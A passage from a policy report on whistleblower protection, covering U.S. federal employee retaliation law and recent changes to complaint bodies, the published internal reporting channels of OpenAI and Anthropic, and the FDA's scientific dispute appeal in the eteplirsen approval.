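### How a complaint proceeds

A reviewer who suffers retaliation normally complains first to the Office of Special Counsel. The Office investigates and can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board, which works much like a court for federal employees, to order a remedy. If the Office closes the case or has not acted within 120 days, she can take it to the Board herself. Someone facing dismissal can usually appeal to the Board directly. An administrative judge hears the evidence, and either side can ask the three-member Board to review the decision. The employee can then go to a federal appeals court.

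Moynihan, who studies public administration, writes in *Politicization in the shadow of the shadow docket* that Congress created both bodies in 1978 to keep employees' complaints from overwhelming the courts. Moynihan adds that the Board typically sides with the government.

The Act itself favours the employee, because it uses the contributing-factor test.

### Garcetti and the duty speech problem

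Lawyers use the term "duty speech" for concerns that employees raise as part of their job. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, concluded that a sheriff's deputy had misrepresented facts to obtain a search warrant, and wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His supervisors continued the prosecution. He said they then reassigned him and denied him a promotion.

In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment's free speech protection did not cover the memo because Ceballos wrote it as part of his official duties. The majority reasoned that employers must be able to judge and control the work they commission. In 2012 the Court declined to hear two cases that might have clarified the rule, including one from a former official in the District of Columbia's inspector general's office, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Supreme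 Court ducks conflict on Garcetti* (2012).

A drug reviewer's negative assessment closely resembles Ceballos's memo. The *Garcetti* majority pointed to whistleblower statutes, including the federal Act, as another source of protection. But the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that then heard nearly all federal whistleblower cases, had already removed much of that protection. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), an official whose job included checking whether farms followed conservation rules had reported farms that did not. The court denied him protection because it held that he was merely performing his duties.

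Congress reversed *Willis* in the 2012 amendment. As a compromise, an employee who makes a disclosure in the normal course of her duties is protected only if the agency acted "in reprisal for" it. A Senate committee called this a "slightly higher burden" than the usual one. In 2017 Congress limited the higher burden to employees whose principal job function is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing".

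There is a reasonable case for treating staff whose job is to report problems differently from other whistleblowers. An auditor may report problems every week, so almost any discipline will come soon after a report. Under the ordinary test, a manager's knowledge of a recent disclosure can be enough to show that the disclosure contributed to the discipline. The agency might then have to defend every poor performance rating with clear and convincing evidence. But someone who reports problems every week also gives managers more reasons to retaliate than anyone else does, and an agency with a well-documented reason for the discipline should be able to prove it.

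### The Farrington case and the senators' bill

Kim Farrington worked for the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates air safety, and raised concerns with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Her retaliation case reached the Merit Board in 2009. The Board eventually ruled against her, holding that her disclosures were part of her job and that she had to prove an improper retaliatory motive. The Federal Circuit upheld that decision on 10 February 2025 without giving reasons.

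Two senators, the Republican Charles Grassley and the Democrat Ron Wyden, and three advocacy groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Grassley and Wyden (2025) argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden* that the Merit Board had never found that investigating wrongdoing was Farrington's principal job function. The Board had relied on general duties in her job description. The Supreme Court warned against this in *Garcetti*, because formal job descriptions often bear little resemblance to what people actually do.

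The brief also argued that even an auditor should have to show only that retaliation was one motive. If she had to prove at the outset that the agency actually retaliated, that question would decide the case, and the rule that the agency must prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence would never apply.

The argument about Farrington's job is stronger than the argument about the burden of proof. The Senate report that called the burden "slightly higher" also described it as showing that the agency acted for "the actual purpose of retaliating", which fits the Merit Board's stricter reading. Farrington's own lawyer, Thomas Devine, told the Federal Circuit that people who regularly investigate wrongdoing as part of their normal duties must prove "an ultimate conclusion of reprisal", according to Fed Circuit Blog. He argued that Congress had meant this requirement for a narrow group.

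The Supreme Court declined the case on 24 November 2025, the same day it denied Trevor Murray's petition against UBS. In March 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill, cosponsored by Wyden, under which staff who investigate wrongdoing would have to meet only the contributing-factor test. Devine says in *Grassley Introduces Bipartisan Legislation Expanding Whistleblower Protections*, published by Grassley's office, that no other American whistleblower law gives duty speech "second class rights". The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

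### How Congress protected nuclear inspectors

Quality inspectors at nuclear plants had a similar problem in the 1980s. They worked for the plant or its contractors, and their job was to write up faults that could be expensive to fix. The Energy Reorganization Act protected workers who took part in official proceedings or in other action to carry out the nuclear safety laws, but it did not mention reports to an employer.

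Appeals courts disagreed about what this meant, so whether an internal report was protected could depend on the state where the inspector worked. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), the Ninth Circuit protected an inspector's internal reports, reasoning that federal regulators relied on inspectors to find faults and that the system would fail if employers could fire them for doing so. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas, agreed a year later. But in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), the Fifth Circuit ruled against an inspector at a Texas plant who had filed his reports only inside the company.

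Congress settled the question in 1992 with language from a bill Wyden had introduced the year before. The amended law expressly protects employees who tell their employer about an alleged violation, and makes no exception for people paid to find violations. It uses the contributing-factor test with a clear-and-convincing defence. California took the same approach in SB 53, which covers safety staff because of their job and sets no heavier burden for them.

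### What a reviewer can rely on

A drug reviewer's principal function is to assess products, not to expose misconduct, so under the 2017 wording she should face only the contributing-factor test. The Merit Board held in *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022) that the heavier burden applies only to employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. *Farrington* makes this less certain. A reviewer's job description will normally mention identifying safety problems, and if a general duty like that is enough, the heavier burden could apply to much of the FDA's scientific staff. But the Federal Circuit's judgment is not binding precedent, so a later panel could decide differently.

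The burden of proof matters most when a manager has two reasons to act. Suppose the reviewer's director resented her negative memo, and she had also missed two deadlines because she kept asking the company for more data. Under the ordinary test, she can use the timing of her dismissal to show that the memo contributed, and the FDA must then prove that it would have dismissed her for the missed deadlines alone. Under the test in *Farrington*, she would have to prove the director's motive, which directors rarely put in writing.

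Her position is also weak if the memo only weighs benefits against risks and recommends refusal, because the agency can call that a scientific disagreement. She would have a stronger claim if she also sent a report to the inspector general or the Special Counsel describing the danger or the broken rule. The Act protects cooperation with those offices whether or not the report reveals a substantial danger. A reviewer therefore gets the most reliable protection by going outside the ordinary review, even though the agency should most want her to speak freely within it.

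### The complaint bodies since 2025

Both bodies that handle federal retaliation complaints have lost independence since 2025. The courts allowed President Trump to remove the head of the Office of Special Counsel, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also fired Cathy Harris, a member of the Merit Board. The Board needs two of its three members to issue final decisions, and for months in 2025 it had only one. It also lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate had not confirmed new members.

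On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of many independent agencies at will. The dissenting justices listed the Merit Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies affected, according to DLA Piper (2026). The next day the Court refused to hear Harris's challenge to her dismissal (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

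The administration argues that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, whom voters elected. The National Whistleblower Center (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the ruling can bias the review of whistleblower cases. Retaliation complaints are made against part of the executive branch, and the president can now dismiss the people who decide them. Moynihan cites a New York Times report that a White House aide told Henry Kerner, the Board's acting head and then a candidate for the permanent post, to follow the administration's legal opinions on presidential power.

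The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy and reports to the president, is also taking over some of the Board's work. It cited the Board's lost quorum as one reason for proposing to decide appeals by probationary staff itself, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Moves to Replace MSPB in Probationary Worker Termination Appeals*. OPM would usually decide those appeals on written evidence, and employees would have no right to a hearing. In July 2026, OPM issued four final rules that moved several types of appeal from the Board to itself, according to Wagner (2026), in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*. OPM cannot abolish whistleblowers' own route to the Board by rule, because Congress established it in statute.

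Some employees no longer think the Board is worth trying. Liz Oyer, formerly the Justice Department's pardon attorney, was responsible for making recommendations on restoring gun rights. She says the department dismissed her in 2025 because she would not recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun. The department has denied that this was the reason. She called the Board "a dead end" and went to court instead (Wagner, 2026, *Former pardon atty calls MSPB 'a dead end,' sues for reinstatement*).

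### Schedule Policy/Career

The Act has never covered officials in "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" posts, most of whom were political appointees. Schedule Policy/Career, a new category of federal job, extends this exclusion to some career staff. President Trump first ordered a version, called Schedule F, in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it. OPM issued the final rule for the revived version in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

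Employees in these posts cannot appeal a dismissal to the Merit Board or take a retaliation complaint to the Special Counsel. OPM (2026) says that the ban on retaliation still applies to them, but that their own agencies will enforce it.

The government's main reason is that career staff are too hard to dismiss. Trump's order putting the rule into effect, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), cites figures indicating that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter think they could remove a seriously poor performer. OPM also argued in its 2025 proposal that many career employees use their positions to advance their own policy preferences instead of the elected president's.

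Critics accept that poor performers should go but object to how the rule handles retaliation. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that also signed the senators' brief, argues in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that the remaining protections will be "merely symbolic" without independent enforcement. An employee who accuses her agency's leaders of retaliation would have to bring the complaint to the agency those leaders run. Everett Kelley, president of the largest federal employees' union, predicts in FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* that people who once felt safe reporting waste and abuse will now fear for their jobs. Unions and advocacy groups are challenging the policy in court.

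Trump's order of 3 June 2026 moved just under 8,000 posts into Schedule Policy/Career, far fewer than the 50,000 or so that OPM had estimated. Officials told reporters that 97% were at the top ordinary pay grade or above, and that there were no plans to add more (MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*). The FDA posts on the list are mainly in policy, budgets, communications and project management. The list includes no FDA medical officers or statisticians, though it includes health scientists and an epidemiologist at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Trump could add reviewers by issuing another order.

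For now, the rule is more likely to affect reviewers through their superiors. A senior official who can be fired at will may be less willing to back a reviewer who objects to a product the White House favours. She would also be easier to dismiss if she retaliated against the reviewer.

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, says disagreement matters only if it leads staff to "actively thwart or undermine" the administration's priorities, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). That distinction is clear enough for a reviewer who writes a critical memo and leaves the decision to others, but much less clear for an official who has to sign the approval and refuses because she thinks the product is unsafe.

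## What channels do AI companies offer, and can staff trust them?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for some of their staff, but most leading AI companies keep the rules of their channels private. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for AI insiders, asked companies in July 2025 to publish them. Its appeal, *Call on AI companies*, reported that only OpenAI, out of six companies, had published a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published only fragments or nothing.

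In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private, and Google DeepMind pointed to Google's general code of conduct. The institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, also scored eight companies' policies in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Three companies got between 7 and 9 points for provisions specific to AI safety, and the other five got zero.

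A zero may only mean that a company had disclosed nothing to score. The high scores also call for caution, because Anthropic's policy was still private and the institute had to rely partly on the company's description of it. AIWI grades how much a company publishes about its reporting system, not whether the system works.

### The two published policies

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. Anthropic's published rules cover only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks. In February 2026, Anthropic updated its policy on reporting these breaches. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the main commitments.

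| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Staff, and apparently research partners and evaluators |
| What they may report | Misconduct, or any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies deal with other matters |
| Who receives it | Compliance; for misconduct also managers, HR, Legal or Security | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or at least one executive who does not report to that officer |
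| Anonymity | Yes | Yes |
| Time limits | For misconduct, acknowledgement within 2 business days and an update within 30 days; for safety concerns, none | "Promptly" |
| Access to the board | If Compliance thinks it appropriate | Quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of confirmed breaches that pose a material safety risk |
| Retaliation | Forbidden, with a possible check 30 to 45 days after some cases close | Forbidden |
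| Published statistics | None promised | None promised |

OpenAI accepts a much wider range of complaints than Anthropic's published channel does. Its employees can report a feature that makes fraud easier, or weak safeguards against a known misuse. Anthropic's channel requires staff to suspect that the company broke its own framework, and a rewrite of that framework in February 2026 probably made breaches harder to identify. Anthropic had decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and that developers should instead argue that the risk is acceptable. It is easier for an employee to spot a missing control than to show that a weak argument is a breach. According to Anthropic (2026), staff were also given a way to ask informally whether something might break the policy, which should help in doubtful cases.

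Anthropic's board hears about every report, including those the company rejects. That makes it harder for one executive to suppress a complaint.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an obvious conflict of interest, because the officer approves decisions to develop and deploy models, interprets the scaling policy, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. In December 2025, reports went to the officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, and complaints about the officer went to the company's president. The July 2026 text lets staff choose who receives their report and requires that a board member receive any complaint about the officer. Both changes are improvements, but if staff complain that the officer read the policy too loosely, the officer may still be the one who interprets it.

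Anthropic has a second safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. It gives its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, it had promised these reports to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

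### A report's path through OpenAI

Suppose the engineer who found a weakness in a sandbox works at OpenAI. Her managers know about the weakness and plan to run the test next week. She reports it anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the Compliance team manages.

OpenAI says it cannot access the data that would reveal who sent an anonymous report. But perhaps four people understand this sandbox well enough to have written her report. In its first published policy, OpenAI (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous users of the line. That ban went further than SB 53, which doesn't forbid companies to try. The 2026 revision contains no such ban.

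Compliance must then decide whether the employee has reported misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern". A misconduct report leads to an investigation, with interviews, a review of documents and a finding on whether someone broke a rule. OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation.

The distinction between misconduct and safety concerns is hard to apply. An *intentional* violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, but "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is listed as an example of a safety concern. If the managers skipped a review that the framework requires, Compliance would have to judge their intent before opening the investigation that could establish it. Breaches of the law count as misconduct regardless of intent, so the engineer would do better to report the skipped review as a suspected breach of SB 53, which requires large developers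 to follow their published frameworks. That gives the company a reason to treat the report as a safety concern instead, since a finding of misconduct would put a possible legal violation on record.

If Compliance treats her report as a safety concern, it consults people who know the subject. Those who know the sandbox best may be the managers who approved the test, or colleagues who answer to them. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct case, but makes no such promise for safety concerns.

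The reviewers then ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but they don't have to ask whether the decision is safe. Her managers have the authority to decide and know about the sandbox's weakness, so Compliance could close the case without anyone fixing it. Compliance could also take the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy doesn't delay the test in the meantime.

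There is a decent argument for handling safety concerns this way. Researchers often disagree about risk, and a formal investigation would treat colleagues as suspects over a difference of judgement. OpenAI also notes that resolving such concerns requires a lot of context. This approach resembles a dissent channel, which suits staff whose warnings have not reached the right people but offers little to those whose managers have already heard and rejected them.

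Reporting misconduct raises a different problem, because under the 2024 policy the Legal team was both a reporting channel and the contact point for questions. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the journalist James Ball called this a major conflict of interest, because the same team would have to respond on the company's behalf. If the engineer later sued for retaliation, the lawyers she had told about her evidence could be helping the company defend the case.

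Giving Compliance charge of the line reduces that conflict. But staff can still report misconduct to Legal, and Security and "Security Legal" are among the teams that may lead an investigation. Security staff questioned the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026. An employee who had talked to outsiders might hesitate to complain to a department that could later ask to see her phone.

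A warning that reaches a company's leaders may still not prompt them to act. Five people told Reuters that concerns about OpenAI's internal security, including staff having too much access to technical documents, had reached executives and the board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work, one source said. The move followed the Hugging Face attack, which may have prompted it more than the warnings did. OpenAI says it protects its most sensitive projects in separate systems.

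### Do internal reports carry more risk?

OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers any good-faith safety concern, which goes well beyond SB 53. But AIWI warns that company policies do not usually give staff rights they can enforce in court, and that American technology companies typically reserve the power to dismiss employees at will. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Managers need to be able to criticise poor work, but a hostile manager could use this exception to disguise retaliation.

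AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that about 75% of the insiders in successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the agency documented. The second figure is weak evidence that reporting internally leads to retaliation, because if most whistleblowers report internally, most of those who suffer retaliation will have done so too.

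Suppose 1,000 people blow the whistle and 100 of them suffer retaliation, including 95 who reported internally first. If 750 of the 1,000 reported internally first, the retaliation rate is about 13% for them and 2% for everyone else, a sixfold difference. If 900 did, the rates are about 11% and 5%, roughly a twofold difference. The SEC's two percentages also come from different sets of cases, so nobody can calculate the true ratio from them.

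Some gap is likely because a company cannot punish an employee for a confidential tip to a regulator if it never learns of the tip. That is a reason to contact an authority early, but it doesn't show that internal channels make managers more vindictive. An internal report may also be the only one that arrives in time to stop a test.

### What staff may tell regulators and evaluators

OpenAI tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell the company first. Unlike the 2024 version, the 2026 revision names Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline. It explicitly includes reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. In a note accompanying the revision, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

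METR, Redwood Research and journalists are not outside authorities in this sense. OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI published it months before dismissing Korbak, who reports hearing that his use of unsanctioned channels was one of the reasons. The published policy does not list the approved channels.

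Staff can talk to evaluators safely when the company arranges it. For a review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk, METR received the unredacted report, a draft internal critique by an Anthropic team and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. Informal conversations, which any joint inquiry needs, are harder because a researcher has to decide on the spot whether a detail is secret.

Unclear rules can silence people even in a company that wants them to talk. Suppose a researcher expects to send an evaluator 200 messages during an inquiry, and thinks each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting her dismissed. By that estimate, her total risk of losing her job is about 18%, so she will probably cut back on all her messages. If a clear rule told her which ten were sensitive, she could get approval for those and send the other 190 without worry.

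OpenAI's research leaders tried to reassure staff in a statement printed in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and said that many researchers already work productively with outside safety groups. But after her dismissal, Jasmine Wang warned former colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why", in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI could give staff more clarity by describing, without names, which kinds of disclosure it treats as a breach of trust and which it forgives.

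Anthropic's rule for dealings with METR is clearer. According to Hindustan Times, employees should share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category. One such category is model architectures, so staff cannot discuss the kind of design that Balesni and Korbak had warned about.

Staff at outside evaluators may see a developer misreport test results, but they have weaker protection because they do not work for that developer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that even the proposed federal law would exclude many of them, because it covers only a company's employees and individual contractors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies may cover some of them, but those policies are only promises.

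### Independent help

AIWI was about a year old when OpenAI revised its policy. The Information describes it as a Berlin group that does research, lobbies for better protection and supports individual whistleblowers. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the survey of AI whistleblowing law with Ganz. More than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, joined its campaign for companies to publish their policies. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer he would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

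An independent adviser can help an employee work out whether her concern fits a law and which channel to try first. AIWI says many employees do not know that their company has a reporting system until it is too late, but gives no figures. An employee should be careful about what she tells any adviser. AIWI, for example, is not a government authority, so sending it confidential documents could itself count as unauthorised disclosure. She can describe her problem in general terms and keep the documents for a lawyer who can advise her on what she may lawfully share.

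### Is heavy use of a channel a good sign?

AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and whether the people who reported were satisfied. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about the use of its reporting system. Publishing such figures regularly would help, but a company might fear that many reports would look bad.

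The best-known evidence suggests that a high number of internal reports shouldn't be read as a bad sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, including the one Anthropic uses. Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports had fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines.

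An earlier version of the study measured how actively companies used their internal reporting systems by the number of reports, the detail in them and how often managers followed up. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, companies that used their systems more actively faced fewer lawsuits.

The number of reports a company receives depends on how many problems it has and how willing its staff are to report them. Suppose one company has ten serious problems and its staff report two, while another has five and its staff report four. The second company receives twice as many reports but has half as many problems, and only one goes unreported, compared with eight at the first.

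Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, went further than the data allow when they took a high number of reports as a sign that managers were trying to get ahead of trouble. Good managers may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, such as treating staff well or keeping careful accounts. Welch's article in Security Magazine adds to this doubt. It reports that companies with busier hotlines were also more profitable, and the hotlines probably did not produce all of that difference. NAVEX has a commercial interest in the result, though that does not make its data wrong.

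The finding may not carry over to AI safety. Ordinary hotlines receive complaints about theft, harassment and false accounts, for which a company can face lawsuits or fines. A developer could ignore repeated warnings about an unsafe test and pay no fine if the test broke no law and nothing went wrong that year. To judge a safety channel, outsiders would need to know how often reports changed a test or a release.

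## How do regulators handle a formal scientific disagreement?

An FDA scientist who loses an argument over a drug can appeal through a written procedure that ends with the agency's commissioner. The procedure is a channel for dissent rather than whistleblowing. In 2016 a senior official appealed to the commissioner in a dispute over eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, and the FDA later published many of the documents.

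### From the file to the commissioner

The procedure starts with the file on the decision, which under a federal rule, 21 CFR 10.70, must contain the recommendations of the individual employees who handled it. These must "reveal significant controversies or differences of opinion and their resolution", according to the text on FindLaw. An employee working on the matter can add a memo with her own views, and her managers can't keep it out of the file even if they overrule it.

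The next stage takes place inside one of the FDA's centres, such as the one for drugs. Luciana Borio, then the agency's acting chief scientist, set out the drug centre's rules in a memo on the eteplirsen case (Borio, 2016, in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*). An employee who can't agree with her team sends a written statement of the dispute to the manager one level above whoever made the decision. That manager answers in writing, and the employee can appeal in the same way up to the centre director.

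If a decision could seriously harm public health, an FDA employee who disagrees with it can also ask for a special panel. The panel typically has one technical expert, one member from a list the employee supplies and, if possible, one from outside the FDA. It examines the science and advises the centre director, who makes the decision.

Under a staff manual guide (FDA 2009, last changed in 2021), an employee who is still dissatisfied has 10 days to appeal to the agency as a whole. The chief scientist chairs the board that hears these appeals. Its members include the centres' ombudsmen, but the ombudsman from the centre in dispute takes no part in the deliberations. The board should report within 60 days of the appeal, and the commissioner should rule within 90.

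The board reviews whether the centre followed its own procedures, considered all the relevant evidence and gave the employee a chance to make her case. It doesn't decide who is right about the science. If the centre failed on any of these points, the commissioner can send the dispute back to the centre director who overruled the employee, so winning an appeal may only get her a second decision from the same person.

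Work on the drug application normally continues during an appeal. The centre director can postpone the decision only if the appeal raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and the delay would not harm the public.

### Advisory committees and published reviews

Advisory committees let people who don't work for the centre director examine the evidence. These outside experts, joined by patient and consumer representatives, question the company and the FDA's reviewers in public and then vote. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, and it did not follow the vote on aducanumab.

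A committee meeting also makes reviewers' doubts public before the decision. *Briefing Memorandum to the Committee* (Dunn, Bastings and colleagues, 2016) gave the committee the review team's assessment of eteplirsen in April 2016, five months before the FDA approved the drug. Without a meeting, outsiders usually learn of a disagreement only when the FDA publishes its reviews after an approval.

This check may be weakening. George Tidmarsh, who ran the drug centre for part of 2025, said he would like to stop convening committees on individual drugs because he did not think they were needed.

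### The evidence on eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy have almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells as they contract. They lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. Sarepta, which makes Elevidys, also makes eteplirsen, a drug that causes muscle cells to skip one section of the dystrophin gene. This lets patients with certain mutations, about 13% of the total, make a shortened but partly working protein.

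Sarepta's first trial had 12 patients. Four took a low dose, four a higher dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks all 12 took the drug. The treated boys did no better on the main test, which was how far they could walk in six minutes. A 2013 paper on the trial nevertheless reported a striking rise in dystrophin. The FDA asked three pathologists to read the images again without knowing which patient or date each came from, and most of the effect disappeared.

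Much of the confusion came from the method. The paper's main figures came from staining slices of muscle and counting a fibre as positive if it contained any dystrophin. The Western blot, a test that measures the amount of dystrophin, showed an average of 0.93% of the normal level after 180 weeks of treatment. Nobody could say how much of that had appeared since treatment began, because usable samples from before treatment survived for only three patients.

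The FDA then asked for samples from a later trial, taken from the same muscle before treatment and after 48 weeks. In the 12 boys with usable results, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of normal, depending on how the analysts handled readings too low to measure. The rise was statistically significant, but Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would normally have decided on the drug, thought the boys would need about 10% of normal to change the course of the disease.

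### Woodcock and Unger

Unger and Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, both thought that dystrophin was the right thing to measure and that the drug increased it. They disagreed about whether such a small increase was "reasonably likely" to help patients, which is the legal test for accelerated approval.

Woodcock argued that nobody had established a minimum useful amount of dystrophin. She believed the usual figure of 10% came from staining studies whose readings were about ten percentage points too high. She also cited boys with a different mutation, who seem to make traces of dystrophin naturally and who keep walking about two years longer than other patients. Even a few more months of walking would matter to a boy with a fatal disease and no other specific treatment.

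Unger replied that she had never explained how a gain of about three parts in a thousand would help anyone. Boys who had taken the drug for about three and a half years were getting worse at roughly the rate he would expect without it. But he thought it might work at a higher dose. In monkeys, raising the dose from 5 to 40 milligrams per kilogram made little difference, but at 320 milligrams the effect on the gene was more than ten times as strong. He proposed testing much higher doses before approval.

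Unger had the stronger argument about the evidence. Woodcock gave good reasons to doubt the 10% threshold, and her comparison suggests that small amounts of dystrophin can matter, but neither point shows that this drug produced enough.

The review team unanimously recommended refusal. The statisticians, the clinical pharmacologists and John Jenkins, who ran the Office of New Drugs, agreed. On 25 April 2016 the advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval, and three of the six votes in favour came from its patient and consumer representatives.

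Woodcock told the appeal board that she had leaned towards approval since 2014 and had tried to persuade the reviewers. She had directed them to join her at between six and twelve meetings with patient groups, which sick boys often attended. On 4 May, before seeing drafts of the team's final reviews, she told them she intended to approve the drug. She signed her decision on 14 July, two days before Unger finished his.

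### The appeal

Unger appealed on 18 July. He and Woodcock had agreed to skip the special panel, which could have taken another 50 working days. The panel would have advised Woodcock, and Unger was sure she had made up her mind.

The board reported three weeks later. It found that Unger had an adequate opportunity to argue his case, as he himself admitted, and that Woodcock had considered the relevant evidence. It therefore advised against sending the dispute back to her.

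But the board called her early involvement "troubling" and feared it had discouraged debate. When she circulated her draft decision, only three people commented, and only Jenkins criticised its substance. One reviewer told the board that he knew the research well and that parts of her reasoning were new to him, but that he had said nothing because he thought the decision was already made.

The board also noticed a gap in the procedure, because only Woodcock had formally reviewed Unger's scientific objections, and she had ruled in her own favour. The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. Borio, as acting chief scientist, added her own opinion that the data did not support approval.

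Califf circulated a draft ruling on 13 September and gave the officials until the end of the next day to point out significant factual errors. Unger objected that Woodcock had signed before learning of a discrepancy he had found in the staining results. Two rounds of analysis of the same three patients' pre-treatment tissue had given results that differed roughly tenfold, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Borio complained that the draft never mentioned how small the increase in dystrophin was. The final version did discuss whether the amount was sufficient.

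On 16 September, 60 days after the appeal, Califf let the decision stand, writing that he would "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority to make the decision". He found no sign that patients or other outsiders had unduly influenced her, and said the case should not set a broad precedent, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September. Ronald Farkas, who had led the review, had recently left the agency.

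Califf later explained that he did not think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions", as BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016) reports. That is a sensible rule in an agency whose staff worry about political interference. But because the board may examine only procedure, following that rule meant that nobody independent of the dispute ruled on the science.

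### What the appeal achieved

Califf's ruling became public on the day of the approval, and the FDA later released emails and other documents. Doctors, patients and insurers could read why the FDA's experts doubted a drug that cost about $300,000 a year. Califf also suggested discussing a formal correction or retraction of the 2013 paper. Its lead author, Jerry Mendell, called the allegations "unfounded" and declined to seek either, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*.

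According to the record, Woodcock also told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", a remark she might not have made in public. She said that without an approval, the company could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. A company's finances are not part of the legal test for approval. Her stated aim was to keep the research going, so an official can end up protecting a company's income because she wants the drugs it may develop next.

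Unger warned that the approval would set a precedent and that the drug would probably stay on sale whether or not anyone confirmed that it worked. The FDA has since granted accelerated approval to two similar Sarepta drugs, Vyondys and Amondys. BioPharma Dive (2025) reported that both missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial. For eteplirsen, the FDA required only a study of whether higher doses work better, which might not show whether the original dose slows the disease.

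In June 2026 the agency agreed to consider full approval for Vyondys and Amondys, based on that trial and data from ordinary medical practice. It aims to decide by 28 February 2027, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Accepts sNDAs for Sarepta's AMONDYS 45 and VYONDYS 53* (2026).

### The case for leaving the decision to senior officials

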